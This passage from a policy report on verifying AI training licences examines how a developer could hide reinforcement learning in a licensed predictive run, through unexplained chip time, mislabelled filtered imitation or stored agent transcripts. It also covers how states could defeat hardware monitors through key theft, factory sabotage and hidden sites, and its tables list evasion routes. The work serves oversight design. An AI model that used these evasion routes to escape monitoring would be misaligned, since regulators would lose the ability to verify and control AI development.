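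A chip's location doesn't establish who is using it, because companies can rent computing power in other countries. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented chips supply two-fifths of China's AI computing power, and the Commerce Department issued a rule in November 2026 to restrict the practice. The American measures apply only to chips abroad. If a developer did its licensed run in Texas, neither Nvidia's new requirement nor the Chip Security Act would cover it.

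Fleet Intelligence might eventually provide some evidence about workloads, because it already collects performance readings like those Rahman and Tajdari used to recognise training. A regulator could require developers to submit these readings before it renewed their permits. The chip would have to sign the readings first, and researchers would still have to show that the readings can be used to distinguish reinforcement learning from predictive training.

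## Worked example: reinforcement learning hidden in a licensed predictive run

Suppose a regulator licenses a developer to train a predictor on 10,000 accelerators for 90 days. Each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, as in the earlier H100 examples, so the run takes 21.6 million chip-hours and about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer secretly wants to train an agent as well. It could run a reinforcement-learning stage in chip time that the verifier can't account for, or record the stage in full but mislabel it.

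### What fits into an unexplained 2%

If the verifier can account for 98% of the chip time, the remaining 2% is 432,000 chip-hours, enough for about 6.2 × 10²³ operations. That is six times the draft treaties' limit for post-training. The developer could divert 200 chips for all 90 days, or the whole cluster for 43 hours. It could also understate its chips' speed by about 2%, which would free the same amount of time without leaving a gap in its log.

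Figures from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, give an idea of what a developer could do with this time. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn an existing language model into two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800s (a version of the H100 with slower links between chips), or 101,000 chip-hours. Training R1 took "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours" on the same number of chips. Four days is 96 hours, so R1 required either 41,000 or 49,000 chip-hours, and the two models together required 142,000 or 151,000. The unexplained 2% would cover either total about three times over.

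*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on a hard mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning. The cost figures exclude training the original language model, but a cheating licensee wouldn't have to pay for that separately, because the licensed run would produce a suitable model.

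R1 is an imperfect guide to how much computing it takes to train an agent. It couldn't use tools such as search engines, and training a model to carry out long tasks with software probably takes more computing. Better algorithms would reduce the amount needed.

### How much error a licence could tolerate

To rule out a hidden stage as large as both DeepSeek runs combined, the verifier would have to leave less than 0.66% of the licensed chip time unexplained. For a stage the size of R1-Zero alone, the limit would be 0.47%. A cautious regulator would also plan for methods that need less compute. If a developer needed only a tenth of R1-Zero's chip-hours, the verifier could leave only about one hour per chip unexplained over 90 days.

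The percentage depends on the size of the licensed run, so a licence should state its tolerance in chip-hours.

| Licensed run | Total chip-hours | Share that would cover both DeepSeek runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips for 29 days | 696,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 chips for 90 days | 21.6 million | 0.66% |
| 100,000 chips for 90 days | 216 million | 0.066% |

Measuring energy use isn't nearly precise enough to detect the hidden reinforcement learning. For a run at 40% of capacity, Kimpson and colleagues' tightest limit left room for hidden work equal to about 5% of capacity. In this example, that is over seven times what both DeepSeek runs would need. The Alignment Forum proposal to account for 95% of a cluster's computation would leave similar room.

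Genuine downtime needn't count against the developer. A cluster that breaks down for one day in 90 loses 1.1% of its time, but power sensors could help confirm that the chips were idle.

Chip-hours are also a better measure than operations, because text generation takes up much of reinforcement learning and often leaves a chip's arithmetic circuits idle while they wait for data from memory. If DeepSeek's chips averaged less than about half the speed assumed here, the two runs together used fewer than 10²³ operations, which would have kept them within the draft treaties' limit for post-training.

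### A complete record with the wrong label

Now suppose the developer records every job. It runs a checkpoint on 10,000 programming problems and logs the job as an evaluation. It then uses a script to delete the answers that failed and logs this as quality filtering. Finally, it trains the model to predict the remaining text and logs this as predictive training. Every hash matches and each label is defensible, but a developer that repeats these steps is doing reinforcement learning.

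A short calculation shows why. Let π_θ(y) be the probability that a model with weights θ produces the answer y, and let r(y) be 1 if the answer succeeds and 0 if it fails. The model's success rate is

ρ(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) r(y),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Reinforcement learning with this reward moves the weights in the direction that raises ρ fastest, which is the policy gradient. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the policy gradient is

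∇ρ(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) r(y) ∇log π_θ(y).

Predictive training, or maximum-likelihood training, raises the average log probability of the examples in the training data. If the current weights are θ₀ and the developer has deleted the failures, the answer y makes up a share π_θ₀(y) r(y) ÷ ρ(θ₀) of the remaining data. Dividing by the success rate makes the shares add up to 1. The gradient of predictive training at θ₀ is therefore

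Σ [π_θ₀(y) r(y) ÷ ρ(θ₀)] ∇log π_θ₀(y) = ∇ρ(θ₀) ÷ ρ(θ₀).

The gradient from predictive training on the model's correct answers equals the policy gradient divided by the success rate. Both methods therefore push the weights in the same direction, and the developer can cancel the difference in size by adjusting the learning rate. For example, suppose a single weight θ sets the chance of a correct answer at p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−θ)), and p is 0.2. The policy gradient is p(1 − p), or 0.16. The predictive gradient is 1 − p, or 0.8, which is five times as large because the success rate is one in five.

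Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves the same result for sequences of decisions. The match is exact only at the weights that produced the samples. If the developer takes several training steps on one batch of successes, the later steps move the model toward a fixed target, the earlier model's behavior when it succeeded. Russo also proves that a model that reaches this target succeeds at least as often as the earlier model did.

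Each round helps more when the model's choices have a larger effect on success. Suppose a model uses two approaches equally often, one that succeeds 90% of the time and one that succeeds 10% of the time. Nine-tenths of its successes come from the better approach, so a model that imitates those successes perfectly will choose that approach 90% of the time. Its success rate rises from 50% to 82%, and a second round would raise it to 89%. In Russo's example, the approaches succeed 50.5% and 49.5% of the time, and one round raises the success rate from 50% to only 50.005%.

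Developers already train models this way. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) lists several published methods, including STaR, that train a language model on its own filtered output. DeepSeek also included a round of filtered imitation in R1's training, between two stages of reinforcement learning.

GRPO, the main algorithm behind R1, learns from failures as well as successes. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that when answers are graded only as right or wrong, GRPO amounts to supervised learning with positive weights on correct answers and negative weights on incorrect ones. Negative weights would look odd in a record of predictive training, which is meant to make the training data more likely. But a developer can avoid them by dropping the failures, which also keeps training stable, according to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*.

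The verifier therefore can't rely on the arithmetic to distinguish reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares their gradients, and both contain the term ∇log π. In fine-tuning, the answers come from a fixed collection of expert examples, while in reinforcement learning they come from the current model and the reward determines their weight. So the verifier has to know which program wrote each training example and when. FlexHEG's compute graph or a chain of attested hashes could trace a batch back to the model's own output, unless the developer took the text out of the cluster, altered it slightly and brought it back as a new file.

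### Committing to the data before the run

Requiring the developer to commit to all its training data before the run starts, as suggested earlier, would break this loop. The developer would hash each document, then keep hashing the results in pairs until a single 32-byte hash remained, and send that hash to the regulator. This structure, a Merkle tree, lets the developer prove later that a document was in the original dataset by supplying one hash for each level of the tree. A billion documents need 30 levels, so each proof takes 960 bytes. An attested training program or a FlexHEG device could reject any document without a valid proof.

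If the starting weights also come from a hash of the data, as in Choi and colleagues' protocol, the dataset can't contain samples generated with those weights. A developer could first do the run on other machines and collect the successful answers, but adding these to the dataset would change the starting weights, so the samples would come from a similar model rather than the one being trained.

Either a similar model or a very different one may be good enough. As in the computer logs example, the developer could commit to stored transcripts of a capable agent's successes. These transcripts give training a fixed target, much like the later steps in Russo's analysis. This can work well in practice. Guo and colleagues trained smaller models on R1's reasoning, and these outperformed the ordinary versions of the same models.

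Inspectors would be unlikely to find such transcripts by chance. A model with 200 billion weights would need about 26 trillion tokens to use up this licence, by the rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token. If documents average 1,000 tokens, that is 26 billion documents. A million agent transcripts would make up one document in 26,000, so inspectors would have to read about 78,000 random documents for a 95% chance of seeing one. An automated scan of the whole dataset would be more practical, but the developer could try to disguise the transcripts.

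### Whether the rule would allow Scientist AI

The licence exists to allow systems like Scientist AI, so the rule shouldn't forbid the way its designers plan to train it, and at first sight it doesn't. The original proposal by Bengio and colleagues suggested a training objective that doesn't depend on interactions with the real world. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out formal requirements. The system's main component, the Predictor, must learn from a fixed dataset, and nothing in the training may reward or select a model because of the consequences of releasing its answers. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded, gives the same account in plain language.

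However, the training also uses statements that aren't in the dataset. Most text enters the dataset only as a record that someone said something, such as a chemist writing "compound C is toxic". If the Predictor learned only from such records, it might learn what chemists tend to write instead of whether C is toxic. A second model, the Explainer, therefore proposes unobserved statements that could explain the record, which must include "compound C is toxic" itself. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true, the system samples "true" or "false" from those estimates, and the results help update the Predictor's weights.

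These samples depend on the current weights, so the developer can't hash them before the run. A rule that allowed only data from the original commitment would forbid Scientist AI.

Bengio and colleagues have not yet decided on the exact training method, and they leave finding efficient ways to approximate the ideal probabilities to future work. One candidate is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet. As an early implementation, they cite a 2022 paper that used GFlowNets to learn causal structures. *Generative Flow Networks for ML Researchers* explains that a GFlowNet learns a policy that generates each object with a probability proportional to e^R, where R is the object's reward. If molecule A has a reward of 4 and molecule B a reward of 2, the network generates A about 7.4 times as often as B. A system trained only to maximise reward would always generate A.

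A GFlowNet usually learns by generating objects and receiving a score for each, and its current state can influence which objects it tries. In *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets*, Malek, Laajil and colleagues train a second network to find cases where the first performs badly. GFlowNet training would probably look much like reinforcement learning to a sensor or workload classifier, because a policy generates samples, a program scores them and the weights change. A FlexHEG scan that allowed no sustained text generation would raise an alarm throughout an honest run.

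Requiring random starting weights, as suggested earlier, works better. The finished Predictor wouldn't start from a pre-trained language model. Bengio and colleagues do suggest experiments that start from one, and those would need a different licence.

The regulator couldn't drop the ban on reinforcement learning, because the safety argument for Scientist AI depends on it. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. Here R is the largest share of dangerous models among randomly initialised ones with similar training error, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. They argue that C should be small because nothing in the training rewards particular outcomes in the world. If the developer added a hidden stage that rewarded such outcomes, there would be no reason to expect C to stay small.

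### Narrower rules

A more suitable rule would require a commitment to the observed data and let the model generate statements during training under certain conditions. For example, the regulator might have to approve the exact program that scores those statements, and attestation could show that the run used it. The approval must also fix the scale of the rewards. If a developer multiplied the two molecules' rewards by 10, the GFlowNet would generate A about 485 million times as often as B, so in practice it would be maximising reward.

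Another condition could forbid the training program from sending the model's output to any external environment, meaning anything that responds to that output, such as a web browser, a simulated office or a human user. This would exclude the training most likely to produce a capable agent. Network taps could help enforce the condition, but a developer could run a simulated environment on the cluster's own host processors, so the verifier would also need attestation for the programs running there.

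R1-Zero's training could pass the second condition. DeepSeek based the reward on whether the model's final answers matched known correct ones, which requires only a fixed set of questions and answers. The approved scoring program would therefore have to distinguish R1-Zero from the Explainer, and the two may be quite similar. If the Explainer learns from how much its statements improve predictions, both systems generate a chain of reasoning and receive feedback based on the result. Bengio and colleagues compare the Explainer's output to chains of thought and cite STaR, the filtered-imitation method mentioned above.

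In Scientist AI, the Predictor has to judge whether each statement is true, and the training penalises probabilities that contradict one another. A verifier would find these distinguishing features in the source code, not in a chip's power use or network traffic. It would be safer for the regulator to license a specific program that experts have reviewed than to license "predictive training" in general and rely on the hardware to detect it.

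Banning all agent transcripts would also go too far, because a useful predictor must understand how agents behave. Scientist AI's dataset would record each transcript as a statement that a named agent took certain actions, with the source and date, and a licence could require that format. The format wouldn't remove the risk. Bengio and colleagues claim that their Predictor would retain enough information to recover a language model's ordinary next-word predictions, so a user could still ask it what a successful agent would do next.

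Two kinds of selection would get past all these rules. The first is the choice of checkpoint. Bengio and colleagues forbid choosing a checkpoint for the effects it would have after release, but hardware can't show why a developer chose a particular one. The licence could instead fix the choice in advance, for example by letting the developer release only the final checkpoint.

The second is the choice of data for the next licensed run, which may include observations of what happened after the previous Predictor's release. If the developer kept only the cases that turned out as it wanted, each licensed run would become one round of filtered imitation, even though its data commitment would be valid. The regulator would have to examine how the developer selected the new data.

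### Which evidence would reveal each deviation

The table leaves out protective enclosures, location checks and operating permits, because none of them shows what a chip computed.

| What the developer does | Evidence most likely to reveal it | How the developer might still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Runs reinforcement learning in unexplained time on declared chips | FlexHEG records from every chip, checked against power readings | Understate the speed of the declared work |
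| Trains on undeclared chips and adds the resulting change to the licensed weights | Regular checkpoints, which show a sudden jump in the weights | Make the change too small to stand out |
| Adds undeclared data to a declared run | An attested hash of all the data the program read, or replay of random segments | Steal the attestation key and put the extra data in segments that nobody replays |
| Trains on the model's own successes and calls them ordinary text | A data commitment made before the run, or a compute graph | Use successes collected earlier from a similar model |
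| Trains on stored transcripts of other agents | Inspection of the committed dataset by people or software | Disguise the transcripts |
| Changes the reward or its scale in an approved program | An attested hash of the program and its settings | Exploit a flaw that the reviewers missed |
| Releases the checkpoint with the most useful effects | A hash of the released weights, if the licence fixes the choice in advance | Complete several licensed runs and release the preferred one |
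| Applies reinforcement learning to the finished predictor elsewhere | Power sensors on the developer's other declared clusters | Use undeclared chips |

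## Retrofit time and state-level adversaries compared

FlexHEG records would be the best evidence of reinforcement learning hidden in unexplained chip time, but no data centre has the hardware to produce them. Until one does, a verifier is limited to what it can add to existing machines. The wait for something better depends mostly on how deep in the machine the change goes, and even the better version may not be good enough, depending on who might cheat.

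### Software, firmware, added hardware and new chips

Software changes are the quickest because developers can make them without a chipmaker's help. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne noted that two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, were already using existing enclaves to build signed records of training. As with any attestation, a developer could still run other programs without attesting to them.

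Firmware takes longer to arrange because the manufacturer has to sign it. Once the manufacturer agrees, an update can reach chips already in use. A server contains parts from several companies, so the maker of a network card could cooperate even if the maker of the accelerator refused. The main weakness is voltage glitching, in which an attacker disturbs the power supply at the instant the chip checks the signature. An unprotected chip may then accept unsigned firmware.

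Added hardware includes enclosures, power probes, network taps and replacement network cards. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* favours methods that fit existing accelerators, because manufacturers keep selling chips without verification mechanisms and each year of delay adds to the number that need retrofitting. Added hardware could also cover chips in countries that can't buy Nvidia's newest models. However, an attacker can detach it more easily than a mechanism inside the chip, and the verifier has to guard it in transit to the data centre.

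New chips would be the most secure option but by far the slowest. Signals that stay inside a chip are hard to intercept, and if the checking processor is part of the same chip as the accelerator, nobody can divert accelerators before the processor is installed.

| Type of change | Whose help it needs | Estimated wait |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The developer's | Possible now within one server |
| Firmware | The maker of the chip or component | About a year for Petrie's operating licences |
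| Added hardware | The data centre's, and sometimes the chipmaker's | 2–4 years for FlexHEG, if it proves easy to integrate |
| New silicon | The designers of all leading accelerators | 3.7–7.9 years |

These periods start when somebody begins serious work, so every year without a project pushes the dates back by a year.

### How new chips displace old ones

The estimate for new silicon is the sum of two periods. Petrie and Aarne guess that chip designers would need 1 to 4 years to change all the leading accelerators. Nvidia doesn't publish its schedules, but some sources told them that a major redesign takes three years. They then add the time it takes after a new generation launches for the previous one to stop being useful for frontier development, which is 2.7 to 3.9 years according to the research institute Epoch AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started at the beginning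 of 2027, the changeover would finish between autumn 2030 and late 2034, or between autumn 2032 and late 2033 if the redesign took three years.

The second period depends on how fast companies buy new chips. As of April 2025, Epoch estimated that the computing power of installed Nvidia chips was growing by a factor of 2.3 a year, or doubling every ten months. If total computing power grows by a factor of g each year and companies scrap no chips, today's chips will make up 1/gᵗ of the total after t years. At Epoch's estimated rate, that is about 8% after three years, though the share changes a lot with the growth rate.

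| Yearly growth in computing power | Share held by today's chips after three years | Years until that share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4% | 2.1 |
| 2.3 times | 8% | 2.8 |
| 1.5 times | 30% | 5.7 |
| 1.2 times | 58% | 12.6 |

Petrie and Aarne doubt that rapid growth can continue after 2030, because AI would start to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity. An agreement to restrict AI could slow growth much sooner. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for such agreements and found that two would cap chip production. Under a cap, old chips would remain a large part of the total for many years, so the displacement estimate is least reliable when it would be needed for a treaty.

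Old chips also keep their computing power as their share of the total falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If these chips match the H100 speeds used earlier, 0.1% of them could complete a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 34 hours. They could do the same in 2030, except for any that had broken down.

How much old chips matter depends on what the rules are for. Aarne and Petrie want to govern the most capable systems at any given time. They argue that whoever has the most computing power will stay ahead and can use that lead to defend against weaker systems. If they are right, old chips matter less each year. But the draft treaties set fixed limits, which require somebody to register, retrofit or dismantle the old chips.

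Because a predictor licence is an exception to a general ban, the regulator can decide where licensed runs take place. It could require the latest protection on the 10,000 accelerators in the previous section's example, which are 0.05% of the 20.2 million. The licensed cluster could therefore be ready years before the changeover was complete, though the developer's other chips would remain a problem.

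### A few years or most of a decade

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is the most optimistic large study. It concludes that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps within "a few years". One scheme it describes would install simple, single-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, checked by both sides, for confidential computations. The scheme doesn't require new accelerators and is close to Baker and colleagues' proposed combination of network taps and a trusted cluster.

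This conclusion is based on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms will quickly reduce the computing needed, and that the rules will cover secret military and intelligence work. These assumptions make the conclusion more credible as a technical claim. The "serious effort" condition is harder to meet because it requires governments to pay for equipment before agreeing on the treaty that would use it.

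Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is more doubtful. He rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Cloud companies' billing records, coarse power monitoring, export controls and physical inspections are all at least partly "currently deployable". On-chip counting of operations, proofs of training, FlexHEG and hardware off-switches still need research and development, and these are among the mechanisms he considers most important for a treaty. He estimates that the critical mechanisms will take "6 to 8+ years" in total, although his figures of 18 months to 4 years for development and 4 more years for widespread deployment add up to 5.5 to 8 years.

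Ansari also argues that governments have limited time to act. They can require changes to AI chips fairly easily while a handful of companies make them all, but he thinks this concentration might erode by about 2032 (pessimistically) or 2036 (optimistically). If work had started when his paper appeared in April 2026, widespread deployment would have come between late 2031 and spring 2034, leaving little or no margin in the pessimistic case. The dates are rough because he rated the mechanisms himself from published literature, without consulting a panel of engineers.

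Harack and colleagues forecast when states could verify the rules with equipment added to data centres, while Ansari forecasts when the harder mechanisms would be in widespread use, so their forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Their agreement on other points is weaker evidence than it seems, because the literature is small and some of it shares an author. Onni Aarne co-wrote the Oxford report, the FlexHEG reports and the 2024 study from which Ansari took both periods. Nobody has yet tested any of these schedules by building and deploying the hardware.

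Koopmanschap and Barten worry less about the chips that a verifier can see. They think an international regime could control monitored sites with existing proposals, because someone could cut the power if the monitoring left doubts. That is reasonable for enforcing a ban, but it doesn't help with an exemption, because a licensed run needs the power on. The verifier therefore has to determine what the chips are computing.

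Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden sites the hardest problem. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is usually recognisable in satellite images. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre shipping container with no distinctive equipment outside. They can't rule out that a state actively hiding a site could conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. A site with 10,000 could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, and a container with 100 could complete a prohibited post-training stage in a month.

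### A company, a covert state and an open violator

Petrie and Aarne describe how more powerful adversaries pose a greater danger. A company under domestic law would want to avoid discovery, so it could tell only a few employees, since any of them might talk. It might buy details of a firmware flaw that it could later claim not to have known about, or tamper with a few devices and report them lost. Such secrets can last for a while, as in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, where dozens of employees took part in changes that let cars falsely pass official tests.

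Ordinary breakdowns would give the company plausible excuses to open servers. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused most of the unexpected interruptions. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction and requiring owners to explain any period when a device was off.

A state that secretly breaks a treaty could assign hundreds of specialists to attacking the device, and its intelligence services are experienced at keeping such work secret. The state might also have helped design the device. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a participating state that steers the design of an enclosure so that it is vulnerable to one particular laser attack.

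The Biological Weapons Convention is a poor precedent for relying on imperfect verification as a deterrent, although it has been cited as one. The convention has no formal system of inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining it.

A state that openly breaks the rules could assign thousands of engineers to disable the mechanisms. For example, if 1,000 teams could each disable them on one accelerator a day, the state would have 10,000 unrestricted accelerators in ten days. The mechanisms could then only give other governments time to respond.

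The table compares the mechanisms against each adversary, as judged from the evidence in earlier sections.

| Mechanism | Company under domestic law | State cheating covertly | State breaking the rules openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs checked by replay | Good deterrent if the regulator can see the data | Needs a cluster that both sides trust | No effect |
| Attestation with today's enclaves | Useful if someone else guards the machines | Weak, because the state can extract keys | No effect |
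| Tamper-evident enclosures | Good deterrent | Uncertain, because the state may have a secret way in | No effect |
| The verifier's own taps and sensors | Promising on declared chips | Promising, but blind to hidden sites | Early warning |
| Operating licences | Strong if the meter is well protected | Useful if no single state can issue permits | Delay until permits run out or engineers defeat the meter |
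| Mature FlexHEG | Strong | Possibly adequate after joint design and long testing | Delay, if tampering destroys the chip |

No existing mechanism in the table would be enough on its own against a state acting covertly. A regulator supervising companies is in a much better position because it can combine moderately good hardware with subpoenas, fines and whistleblower protections.

### One chip or thousands

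The number of chips an adversary must compromise depends on its goal. Aarne and Petrie point out that a single compromised device may be enough to smuggle a model out. A few might allow some forbidden post-training, and a large training run would require many.

Hiding a large training run would require altering many chips, because physical tampering affects only one at a time. If the verifier registers each machine, as in Sakurai's scheme, a stolen key can falsify only one chip's records. Hiding a training stage of 10²³ FLOP within a month would therefore take about 100 stolen keys.

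A single theft could be enough in several cases:

- The verifier accepts any genuine key without checking which machine it belongs to. The attacker can then sign false records for the whole cluster with one key.
- Every chip contains the same secret, so opening one exposes them all.
- The key belongs to something above the individual chips, such as the manufacturer's certificate system, the office that signs operating licences or a device that combines many chips' records into one certificate.
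- The attacker opens one chip, finds a flaw and can exploit it on all the others through software.

The first two are design mistakes that a careful verifier can avoid. The third is a reason to require signatures from several separate organisations. The fourth is the hardest to prevent, because an attacker can buy a chip and study it for years without the verifier knowing.

Ansari doubts that even states could tamper with chips on a large scale, because editing the circuits of thousands of chips one by one would cost too much. He is probably right about editing circuits, but factories can make cheaper changes routinely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* mentions 2023 reports of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. If an attack required only rewiring a circuit board, a state could probably set up similar assembly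 lines.

### Sabotage before delivery

Instead of opening thousands of devices, a state could tamper with them in the factory. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from states, because one change to a design or production line can affect every chip made afterwards.

Aarne and Petrie propose several defences. Factory equipment could be locked to the published design unless an international body authorises another. Finished processors would go to randomly chosen test sites run by someone other than the manufacturer. Inspectors would take one device in 1,000 at random, test it thoroughly and compare detailed images of some of the chips with the published design. The sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one corrupted device if a state had slipped in 1,000 of them, but a chance of under 10% if it had slipped in 100.

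Random delivery makes this defence much stronger. Suppose a factory makes a million devices and the cheating developer receives 10,000 of them at random. To expect 100 corrupted devices in its own delivery, the developer would need to corrupt 10,000 of the million. The sample would then include at least one corrupted device with a probability above 99.99%. Corrupting the delivery lottery as well would defeat this defence, so the lottery needs as much protection as the factory.

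Inspecting a sample of chips can't reveal a flaw in the design itself, because every corrupted chip would match the published plans. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could build the enclosures for each other's chips, since each would want an enclosure that the other couldn't open. They don't recommend this for the Guarantee Processor, where a hidden flaw could let one bloc restrict the other's computing. They also warn that the device could subtly sabotage a rival's research by introducing small errors that slow it down. They compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.

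### States that make their own chips

All the plans for new silicon assume that the chipmakers will cooperate or that their governments can force them to. That assumption currently holds for most of the supply. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, and that three companies make the high-speed memory AI chips need. They judge that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today.

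A state that openly makes its own chips could leave the mechanism out of them, or put in a version it knows how to defeat, without needing a secret factory. China is the obvious case, though the experts Ansari cites disagree about how close it is. One describes its chipmaking as generations behind in key areas, while another reports that domestic chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs.

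For such a state, the verifier would do better with its own probes and taps outside the chip, although they would need calibrating for each new model. The verifier would also need a register of the state's chip factories and regular inspections to know how many chips exist.

### How independent the layers are

Since each mechanism has known weaknesses, nearly everyone in this field recommends using several at once. The arithmetic is attractive. If three independent checks each have a 50% chance of catching a violation, together they have an 87.5% chance. But suppose there is also a probability c that one flaw defeats them all. With n checks that each succeed with probability p, the chance of detection becomes

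(1 − c)(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ).

With c at 20%, the three checks have a 70% chance of success. Doubling the number of checks to six raises this to 79%, and so does keeping three checks and halving c to 10%. The mechanisms in this report share several flaws, so a verifier should spend at least as much effort looking for shared flaws as adding checks.

| What goes wrong | What fails together | What could still work |
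|---|---|---|
| An attacker extracts the chips' keys | Attestation, location checks, signed logs and FlexHEG certificates | External sensors, taps and inspections |
| The manufacturer helps the cheater | Attestation, location checks and operating licences | External sensors, and replay on another company's chips |
| The developer understates its code's speed | Schedules in logs, compute graphs and energy accounts | Timing the same code on identical hardware |
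| Someone compromises the trusted cluster | Replay of logs and reruns of tapped traffic | Attestation and inspections |
| The forbidden run is at a hidden site | All monitoring of declared chips | Chip registers, satellites and informants |
| The licence defines "predictive" too loosely | All the hardware | People reading the code and data |

Power probes complement attestation well because an attacker who steals keys gains no control over the current in a cable. Location checks add little to attestation, since both rely on the same key. FlexHEG would take several kinds of measurement, but one processor would sign them all, so they would count as a single layer of defense against an attacker who controlled it.

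The verifier should also count an enclosure with many tamper sensors as one layer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests making the sensors check and trigger one another, which makes the enclosure harder to open but does not add a second layer.

The remaining ways to detect hidden sites rely mostly on people. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to watch for AI researchers who suddenly change their habits and for unexplained industrial buildings. They point to Operation Outside the Box, Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected Syrian reactor, as a case where intelligence found what nuclear inspectors hadn't. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis implies that satellites, electricity records and informants also share a weakness. All three become less reliable as the computing needed for a violation falls, because a smaller site has less visible cooling,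 uses less power and employs fewer people who might talk.
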